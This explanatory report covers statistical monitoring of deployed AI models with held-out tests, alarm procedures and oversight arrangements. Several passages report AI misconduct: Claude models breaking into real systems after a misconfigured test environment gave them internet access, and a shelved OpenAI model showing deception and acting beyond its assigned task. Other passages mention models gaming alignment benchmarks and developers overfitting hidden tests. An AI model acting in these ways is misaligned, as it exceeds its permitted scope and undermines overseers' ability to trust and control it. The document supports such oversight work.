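After a developer repairs a model, the evaluator can start the total at half the limit instead of zero, to catch a failed repair sooner. In the textbook's example, this cuts the average time to detect a fall of one standard error from 10.4 tests to 6.4, and shortens the average time between false alarms only from 465 tests to 430.

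The chart is sensitive to errors in the baseline. A baseline averaged over four weeks has a standard error of 1.25 points. If it is 1.25 points too high by chance, an unchanged model appears to have fallen by that much, and the chart will raise a false alarm after about 38 weeks on average instead of 465. Using more questions for the baseline is probably worthwhile for a check that will run for years.

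### A fixed lifetime chance of false alarm

A cumulative-sum chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. An *anytime-valid test* limits the chance of ever raising one, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results. It works like a series of bets that the model has got worse.

Start with a stake of $1. Before each question, bet a small part of the stake that the model will answer wrongly, at odds that are fair if its accuracy is 55 percent. With one suitable bet size, a right answer multiplies the stake by 0.91 and a wrong answer multiplies it by 1.11. For an unchanged model, the average multiplier is

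0.55 × 0.91 + 0.45 × 1.11 = 1.

The bettor therefore cannot expect to make money unless the model has got worse. The evaluator raises an alarm if the stake reaches $20. If the evaluator followed many unchanged models and stopped betting on each one when its stake reached $20, at most 1 in 20 could reach that level. Any larger share would push the average stake above $1, which fair bets cannot do. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is thus at most 5 percent, a result known as Ville's inequality.

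Here is the same eight-week example, with one stake that starts in week 1 and another that starts in week 5.

| Week | Held-out score | Week's multiplier | Stake started in week 1 | Stake started in week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0% | 0.029 | $0.029 | |
| 2 | 53.5% | 0.46 | $0.013 | |
| 3 | 51.75% | 1.9 | $0.025 | |
| 4 | 56.5% | 0.043 | $0.001 | |
| 5 | 51.0% | 3.4 | $0.004 | $3.40 |
| 6 | 48.5% | 25 | $0.09 | $83 |
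| 7 | 52.0% | 1.5 | $0.13 | $126 |
| 8 | 49.5% | 11 | $1.47 | $1,401 |

The stake from week 1 lost almost all its value while the model was healthy and had barely recovered by week 8. The stake from week 5 would have raised an alarm in week 6, but nobody knew in advance that the fall would start in week 5.

The evaluator can split the dollar into 52 equal parts and start one part each week. The part that starts in week 5 is worth 1,401 ÷ 52, or about $27, by week 8. That is enough to raise an alarm in the same week as the cumulative-sum chart does. The chance of a false alarm over the year is still at most 5 percent.

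The drawback is a longer delay in detecting small falls. The bet size above suits a 5-point fall, and a 2.5-point fall would hardly increase the stake. A smaller bet would detect the 2.5-point fall after roughly 14 typical weeks, compared with about 10 for the chart. Continuing the test indefinitely also means dividing the dollar into ever smaller parts. *E-detectors* (2022), which combines this kind of betting with cumulative sums, notes that if the lifetime chance of a false alarm is held fixed, the delay grows slowly as the change comes later.

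A year-long guarantee is useful if a false alarm would publicly embarrass a developer. If an alarm only leads the evaluator to run more questions, the simpler chart is probably good enough. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes comparing such methods by the average time between false alarms and the average delay in finding a real change.

### Recent work on monitoring deployed models

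Li used a betting test to check whether the AI judge that grades the answers had changed. The judge regularly regraded 200 saved answers that people had already scored. Because those answers never change, a lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge. The test based each bet on earlier results, so Li did not have to guess the size of the change in advance.

On both datasets, the betting test gave false alarms in 3 percent of the unchanged streams. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more generous model, the test caught the change in 97 percent of runs on one dataset and 83 percent on the other. A method related to the cumulative-sum chart, tuned on separate streams, also gave few false alarms but caught the same change in only 8 and 40 percent of runs, respectively. The betting test's advantage is larger here than the invented model would suggest, and it may depend on how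 Li tuned the chart.

The number of saved answers mattered a lot. With only 50 of them, regraded a quarter as often, a harsher judge usually set off the alarm for the system under test first. In 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, the method wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the system.

A frozen reference model can also correct for differences in difficulty between batches of fresh questions. Each week, an evaluator could give the same new questions to the model being evaluated and to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and keep. If both scores fall by 4 points, the new questions are probably harder. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses a related idea for models that predict loan defaults. Its monthly monitor takes the number of defaults as given and tests whether the model still identifies which loans are riskier, so a general rise in defaults does not trigger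 an alarm.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses a shortage of reliable labels by combining a few true labels with many generated by a model. The method raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible current error rate exceeds the highest plausible original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Using the highest plausible original rate protects against false alarms caused by an original estimate that was too low by chance, and the tolerance prevents alarms over real changes too small to matter.

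### How a hidden test wears out

False alarms waste people's time, but a worn-out test can make the held-out score wrong without triggering an alarm. Suppose a developer sends an evaluator 52 model variants, all of which guess at random on 500 hidden yes-or-no questions. The evaluator reports only whether each variant scored above 50 percent, and about half will do so by luck.

The developer now builds a final model that answers each question by a majority vote of the variants, after reversing the unlucky ones' answers. The developer has learned only 52 yes-or-no facts and has seen none of the test questions. The final model will still score about 60 percent on the hidden test, although its true accuracy is 50 percent.

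Blum and Hardt (2015) used a slightly weaker version of this attack in *The Ladder* to test the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. They showed that the false gain grows with √(k ÷ n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles the false gain.

This can happen without the developer intending it. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who followed a common procedure on pure noise. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on the holdout set, although no classifier could truly do better than 50 percent. The score was inflated because the analyst used the same holdout set to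 choose the attributes and to grade the classifier.

### Counting what the developer could have learned

Limiting what the developer learns from the test also limits how closely it can fit the model to the test. Suppose the developer hears only "alarm" or "no alarm" each week. Any strategy for changing the model in response produces one final model for each possible history of weekly results. With H possible histories, there are at most H possible final models, and the strategy in effect fixed all of them before anyone drew the questions.

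For any one of those models, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the test score being wrong by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Multiplying by H covers all of them. Setting the result to 5 percent gives

ε = √(ln(2H ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n).

With 500 questions and at most three alarms in 52 weeks, the number of histories is

1 + 52 + 1,326 + 22,100 = 23,479,

for zero, one, two and three alarms. The table compares this with other amounts of feedback.

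| What the developer learns before the final test | Possible histories | Error bound with 500 questions | Questions needed for a 6-point bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6 points | 500 |
| 52 answers, at most one alarm | 53 | 9 points | about 1,040 |
| 52 answers, at most three alarms | 23,479 | 12 points | about 1,860 |
| 52 yes-or-no answers in any pattern | 4.5 quadrillion | 20 points | about 5,400 |
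| 52 exact scores | about 10¹⁴⁰ with 500 questions | 57 points | about 80,000 |

These are worst cases. The voting attack gained about 10 points, half of what the bound allows, from 52 free yes-or-no answers. Ordinary product development should gain less. Even for a single use, the bound is wider than the usual 95 percent margin of about 4.4 points because it does not rely on a normal approximation.

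An evaluator who imitates a fund's daily disclosure by publishing exact scores every week on the same 500 questions has almost no guarantee left, as the last row shows. Lengthening the test helps less here than in the other rows, because a longer test has more possible scores and therefore more possible score histories. The evaluator can publish exact scores on questions it then retires, but should reveal only alarms for questions it plans to reuse.

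The argument also depends on several conditions:

- The questions are a random, independent sample of the kind of work that the score describes.
- The developer's only information about the questions is the weekly answer. Leaked questions void the guarantee, because the final model can then depend on their content.
- The evaluator retires the test after the third alarm.
- The 95 percent applies to the final model's score. Covering every model tested during the year requires a somewhat wider bound.

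### Three algorithms for revealing less

Dwork and colleagues turn the counting argument into an algorithm called SparseValidate. An analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the holdout set, such as whether a model's score is below 50 percent. The algorithm limits both the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, and it stops when it reaches either limit. If a fixed question would wrongly get a "yes" with probability β, the chance of a wrong "yes" after m rounds of adaptive questioning is at most about mᴮ × β, where B is the limit on "yes" answers. A weekly alarm limited to three "yes" answers fits this design.

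Thresholdout, their other algorithm, returns a number instead of a yes or no. It returns the training-set figure unless that differs from the holdout figure by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the holdout figure with noise added. Each such correction uses up one from a fixed budget. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold and redraws that noise after every correction.

The noise limits how much any answer can depend on any single holdout example. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions an analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of the answers need a correction. A one-sided version uses the budget only when the training-set figure is too high, the error an evaluator would care about most.

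With the proof's constants, the guarantee requires about 15 million holdout questions for 52 figures, three corrections, a 5-point tolerance and 95 percent confidence. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 examples and much less noise than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63 percent. An evaluator with 500 questions would be relying on that kind of experimental evidence, not on the theorem.

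Thresholdout switches from one figure to the other automatically, as the European Union's rule for low-volatility funds does. Neither that rule nor the US one has anything like a budget of corrections. They don't need one because markets produce new prices every day, whereas a fixed set of questions stays the same. A fund also cannot use yesterday's prices to make its holdings worth more today.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm, designed for competitions, stores the best score so far. If a new entry beats that score by more than a set step, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. This hides the small random differences that the voting attack exploits. The worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, though for 500 questions and 5-point steps the formula allows an error of around 50 points.

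A second version sets the step automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best one. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 entries from a real Kaggle competition, and the rankings barely changed. The competition had little overfitting, so this result mainly shows that the method does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable.

The Ladder cannot monitor a deployed model as it stands, because it never publishes a lower score. An evaluator could reverse it and publish only new lows, but the score would then stay low after the model was repaired. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer who tests many variants under different names has the same advantage as a participant with many accounts, so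 the evaluator should count all of a developer's variants against one budget.

### Reusing questions or replacing them

Reusing the same 400 questions every week cuts the standard error of a change in the invented model's score from 3.5 points to 1.6. But because the questions stay the same, their sampling error does not average out over time, and it cancels only if the baseline was measured on those questions too. Each result that reaches the developer also wears out the test a little more, and each run through the developer's servers is another chance for the questions to leak.

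A compromise is to replace only some of the questions at a time. If the evaluator replaces 100 of the 400 each quarter and measures the change on the 300 that remain, the standard error is about 1.9 points, much closer to the error with full reuse than with a fresh test. The new questions should run alongside the old ones for a few weeks before they count, so that they have a baseline. Small errors still add up with each replacement, and after a year none of the original questions is left.

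Using two sets of questions can help the evaluator detect wear. Every week, the evaluator would write a small batch of fresh questions and publish the exact score on them after use. A larger reserve would stay secret, and the evaluator would publish only the alarms it triggers. If the fresh score falls for several weeks and the reserve score does not, either the new questions have become harder or developers have fitted their models to the reserve. The evaluator could use the frozen reference model to help tell which.

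Replacing questions should not restart the allowance for false alarms. Four quarterly tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have up to a 20 percent chance of at least one. The evaluator can limit each quarter's chance to 1.25 percent, or carry the betting test's stake over to the new questions. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) carried the stake over through 100 replacements of its data, and the false-alarm rate was 4.9 percent, against a limit of 10 percent.

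That study also replaced the deployed model with a smaller one. When it calibrated the new model on fresh data, the system missed the right answer 9.9 percent of the time on average, just under the 10 percent target. With the old model's calibration, the rate was 16.4 percent. A new model version therefore needs its own baseline, but the floor should stay the same.

The evaluator should replace questions sooner when more feedback leaves its office. A reserve of questions that has had no alarms or leaks can reasonably last a year. The evaluator should retire it early after three alarms, and immediately after a confirmed leak.

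### When weekly is the right interval

How often to test a deployed model is not settled. Participants in three US government workshops in 2025 asked what the right interval was, and whether the calendar or particular events should determine it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the workshops, lists both as open questions.

A larger monthly test can detect a small decline sooner than a smaller weekly one. At 400 fresh questions a week, the invented model's evaluator uses 20,800 a year. That would be enough for a monthly test of about 1,730 questions, with a standard error of 1.2 points instead of the weekly test's 2.5. With a cut-off three standard errors below the baseline, the first monthly test after a 5-point fall would detect it about 88 percent of the time. The average delay, including the wait for that test, is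 about 2.7 weeks, compared with about 3.5 for the weekly cumulative-sum chart described earlier.

Weekly testing catches large, sudden drops much sooner. The first weekly test after a 15-point drop will almost always reveal it, on average half a week after it happens. A monthly test would take about two weeks. However, monthly testing wears out the test more slowly. With 500 reused questions, the error bound is 11 points after a year of monthly tests (12 free yes-or-no answers) and 20 points after a year of weekly tests (52 answers).

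Weekly testing makes sense if the provider can change the service without notice, if a few weeks of bad answers would do real harm, and if the evaluator can either supply enough fresh questions or reveal almost nothing about the results on a reused set. Monthly or quarterly testing makes more sense for a model whose weights and settings the user controls, since little can change between tests. If experts need a month to write and check each batch, a weekly schedule would only encourage them to rush.

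A weekly test can miss a short failure if the evaluator asks all 400 questions on Monday morning. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug affected 16 percent of one model's requests in its worst hour but far fewer at other times. For the same cost, the evaluator can cover the whole week by asking the questions at random hours, about 57 a day.

Some changes also call for an extra test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can change after deployment, including the mix of users, their requests, the documents a system searches and the model itself. An evaluator could run more questions after an announced update or a burst of complaints. With an ordinary 5 percent test, every extra look adds to the chance of a false alarm. The betting test permits extra looks, provided the evaluator sets each bet before seeing the answer and counts every result, including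 the reassuring ones.

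## What a breach should set off and who should decide

An alarm from the weekly check means the held-out scores have been lower than chance easily explains, but it doesn't establish why. When a money fund breaches its threshold, the board only has to consider promptly whether to act. An evaluator can commit to more by setting the steps, and a deadline for each, before running the first test.

### Five steps and their deadlines

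These proposed deadlines are for an evaluator who tests weekly and keeps a reserve of unused questions. All but the last run from the day of the alarm.

1. Confirm the result within 3 days, using 1,200 questions from the reserve. The questions behind the alarm won't do, because an unlucky draw of questions may have caused it.
2. Check the test for faults within 7 days. The AI judge regrades saved answers, a frozen reference model answers the recent questions, and a person reads a sample of complete transcripts.
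3. Mark the headline score as under review by day 7, even if the search for faults is unfinished.
4. Rerun the headline test on the service that customers use, and decide by day 14. If the old score holds up, it stays, with the held-out result beside it. If the score has fallen, or the questions have leaked, the evaluator withdraws it.
5. If the decline bears on safety, restrict the affected use within a day of confirming it, without waiting for the other steps.

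For the invented model, the alarm is confirmed if the new score is at least 3 points below a baseline averaged over four weeks. A true 5-point fall would be confirmed about 85 percent of the time. An alarm for an unchanged model would be wrongly confirmed about 6 percent of the time, or more often if the alarm went off because the baseline was too high by chance. If the alarm is not confirmed, the evaluator records it and restarts the cumulative-sum chart at half its limit, as it would after a repair.

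The search for faults has to cover the test environment as well as the answer key. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Someone who looked only at the scores would have missed the misconfiguration.

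The third step has a fixed date because an unfinished investigation is otherwise an easy excuse for saying nothing. The fifth can't wait because delay could do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the decline is in questions about drug interactions. Acting on a false alarm would leave a hospital without the model for a few days, but if the decline is real, every day of delay may harm patients. The evaluator can withdraw its recommendation for that use, but only the provider or the hospital can stop it.

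### The invented model from alarm to repair

The invented model's true accuracy on hard questions fell from 55 to 50 percent at the start of week 5, and the chart raised an alarm in week 8. The procedure might then run as follows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The chart's running total reaches 14.0, past its limit of 12.5. |
| 3 | The model scores 50.5 percent on 1,200 new questions, 4.5 points below the baseline. The alarm is confirmed. |
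| 6 | The judge grades the saved answers as it did before, and the reference model's scores are steady. |
| 7 | The report shows the headline score as "90 percent, under review". |
| 10 | The model scores 89.6 percent on the headline test, which is within ordinary noise. |
| 14 | The report prints 50.5 percent beside the 90 and drops its claim that the model solves at least half of the hard problems. |
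| 20 | The developer finds that it compressed the model's weights in week 5 to save money, and restores the originals. |
| 24 | The model scores 54.8 percent on another 1,200 new questions. |
| 28 | The evaluator restores the claim, removes the notice and leaves a dated record of the episode. |

Day 14 is the difficult case because the 95 percent confidence interval around 50.5 percent, from 47.7 to 53.3, crosses the 50 percent floor. Under Epstein's rule, this result would be inconclusive and the test would need more questions. But the model's true accuracy is exactly 50 percent, so no number of questions will settle which side of the floor it is on. The procedure therefore needs a rule for cases where the deadline arrives without an answer. Here the claim lapses unless the evidence supports it, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep making it. After the repair, the interval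 runs from 51.9 to 57.6, entirely above the floor.

Even on this schedule, the report carried no warning for five weeks after the decline began. A company that gives the model 1,000 hard tasks a month would have had nearly 60 extra failures by then. The two large retests also used 2,400 questions, six weeks' normal supply, so an evaluator without a reserve could not meet the deadlines.

### Safeguards taken from the fund failures

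Community Bankers' directors replaced dealers' bids with their own estimates just as the bids worsened. To avoid a similar switch, an evaluator should publish the scoring method before the first result. Some changes will still be necessary, such as when a company retires the model that serves as the judge. The evaluator should then run the old and new methods side by side for at least eight weeks and publish both results, so that readers can tell a change in the grading from a change in the model being tested.

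Nobody should be able to suspend the check quietly. The SEC staff's 2008 relief for money funds at least had public conditions and an expiry date. An evaluator who misses a week should publish a blank entry and the reason for it. After two blanks in a row, the headline score should include a notice that the check isn't running. When testing resumes, the chart's total should continue from where it stopped. Otherwise a developer with a rising total would gain from a short interruption.

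The counterpart of sponsor support is training the model on the questions it failed. If the developer obtains 40 of the 200 questions that the model got wrong and trains it to answer them, its score on the same 400 questions rises from 50 to 60 percent, but its score on new questions stays at 50. This is worse than a sponsor's rescue, because the sponsor's cash covered shareholders' losses, while the extra 10 points don't help users. A provider could also give the evaluator's requests more computing power than it gives paying customers.

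The evaluator can defend against both by testing through ordinary customer accounts, telling the developer only which subjects declined, and using new questions for every retest. The developer should describe the repair in the report. A narrow repair, such as fixing a bug that garbled long documents, can be genuine, and the new questions will show whether it worked.

A developer can see from a published threshold how much decline it can get away with. If compressing the weights saves money and lowers accuracy by 4 points, a developer facing a 5-point threshold might do it. The cumulative-sum chart makes this harder, because a lasting fall of 4 points would set off an alarm after 4 to 10 weeks on average, and the retest would confirm it about 70 percent of the time. The floor is easier to exploit. A developer could let accuracy slide slowly from 55 to 52 percent and stay above the floor, and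 retests might fail several times to confirm a fall that small.

Keeping the threshold secret would make that sort of calculation harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the evaluator had ignored a breach, which seems the greater danger. Publishing the scores along with the threshold is a better remedy, because buyers can then see when a model's scores settle just above it.

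### Who runs the test and who decides

A developer can act fastest, and sometimes it acts against its own commercial interest. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. The decision was probably expensive, because the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

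That expectation also points to a limit of the weekly check. A more capable model would probably have scored higher on both the headline test and the held-out measure, and the gap between them would have raised no alarm. A test of behavior stopped the release. A held-out measure has to include such tests to detect this kind of trouble.

The case is weaker evidence about what a developer would do after release. Shelving a product that no customer has is easier than withdrawing a score that customers rely on. OpenAI also ran the tests and set the passing threshold, so the public can't tell how close earlier models came to failing. A developer can also rewrite its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a dispute over one such change. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's revised safety policy had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally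 if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

An independent board, like a money fund's, would at least separate the decision from the people whose product is at stake. But the Reserve Primary Fund's trustees based their decisions on incorrect figures from the fund's adviser, so a board for an AI report should get its results directly from whoever runs the test.

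Outside evaluators are the obvious candidates for that job. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Three reviews from 2026 show what outsiders can and cannot establish.

In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion. They would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone, but they agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the work.

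The October review covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

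By November METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

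An outside reviewer can catch counting errors, reject weak arguments and report whether it agrees, but it can't detect what the available methods miss. The more confidential material it sees, the more its readers may have to take on trust. A weekly accuracy check avoids part of this problem because the evaluator writes the questions and can publish them after use. A numerical limit also makes a breach easier to identify. Even with extensive access, reviewers were unsure whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold.

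The prospect of outside review can be useful in itself. Anthropic's first search for its cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff found that set while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, which was seven months old.

METR's independence is in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them.

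A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and required evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and can publish without an Anthropic veto. That answers part of the objection, but METR still can't make Anthropic do anything. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

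Only a regulator could have powers that a developer cannot revoke. It could demand records, fine a company for hiding a suspended check and order it to restrict a dangerous use. But a regulator would struggle to write hundreds of expert questions a week, and a formal order may take longer than 14 days.

The most sensible arrangement is probably for an outside evaluator to run the test and automatically post the under-review notice, under a contract that the developer can't end during a breach. A board on which the developer has no majority would decide whether to withdraw the score, and the score would be withdrawn by default if the board missed its deadline. The developer would make the repair. A regulator would step in when safety was at stake or someone broke the rules.

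### What the state laws require

Three US states have laws on the most advanced AI models, and none appears to require a weekly held-out test or publication of a gap.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Cooley (2026).

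Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Compressing the invented model's weights may or may not count as a substantial modification. The report must cover items such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, but benchmark scores are not among the required contents.

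The laws target much larger harms than a 5-point fall in accuracy. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois act, defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lists help with making biological or chemical weapons as one example. A decline in a model's resistance to requests for such help could therefore matter under the act, while a decline in its ability to fix software normally would not.

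Independent audits offer an indirect route, however. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Akerman, another law firm, explains that the auditor checks whether the developer is following its own stated protocols. If a developer wrote the weekly check into its safety framework, an auditor could ask whether the tests had run and the notices had been posted on time. The developer could later remove the check, but it would have to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. An annual audit would find a skipped week long after it mattered, though the prospect of an audit might discourage skipping.

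Customers could not enforce any of this in Illinois or New York, because both states' laws rule out private lawsuits (Wilson Sonsini). Lawmakers are considering stronger outside checks. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license the organizations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. These audits could include a held-out test if the rules required one.

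### Publishing every gap or only breaches

Publishing the gap every week would let readers see a decline before it became a breach, notice missing weeks and check that the evaluator had responded on time. If the gap were kept secret, they would have to rely on the evaluator's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a broader case against opaque judgment. She argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies when there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. A weekly accuracy gap is a far more modest measurement than the ones she has in mind, but researchers would need the whole series, including the uneventful weeks, to find out whether it predicts anything useful.

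One reason to publish only breaches is that weekly scores are noisy. With 400 fresh questions a week, an unchanged model would appear to lose 5 points or more from one week to the next about four times a year, and journalists and competitors could publicize each apparent drop as a real decline. Another reason is that if the evaluator reuses questions, exact weekly scores help a developer fit its models to the test.

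Neither problem justifies publishing nothing. For fresh questions, the evaluator can publish the scores with error bars, along with the chart's running total, which varies less than the scores do. For reused questions, it can at least confirm each week that the test ran, even when there is no alarm.

AI evaluators have less reason than money funds to worry about publishing the gap. Fund shareholders who see it widen can redeem at once, at the expense of those who stay. A customer who stops using a weakened model doesn't make it worse for the others, so publishing the gap can't start that kind of run.

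But users of a model have no equivalent of redemption, since they can't sell back the bad answers they have already received. They can have staff check the model's work on hard tasks, send those tasks elsewhere, or ask the provider for an earlier dated version if it still offers one. Switching to a rival may help less than it seems. The rival that scores 52 percent on the held-out measure would prevent about 20 failures per 1,000 hard tasks, compared with the 50 that the decline had added, and the company would have to test the new model on its own work first. Customers who can't switch quickly would do better to negotiate in advance for a refund, or a right to cancel, that takes effect when the evaluator confirms a breach.
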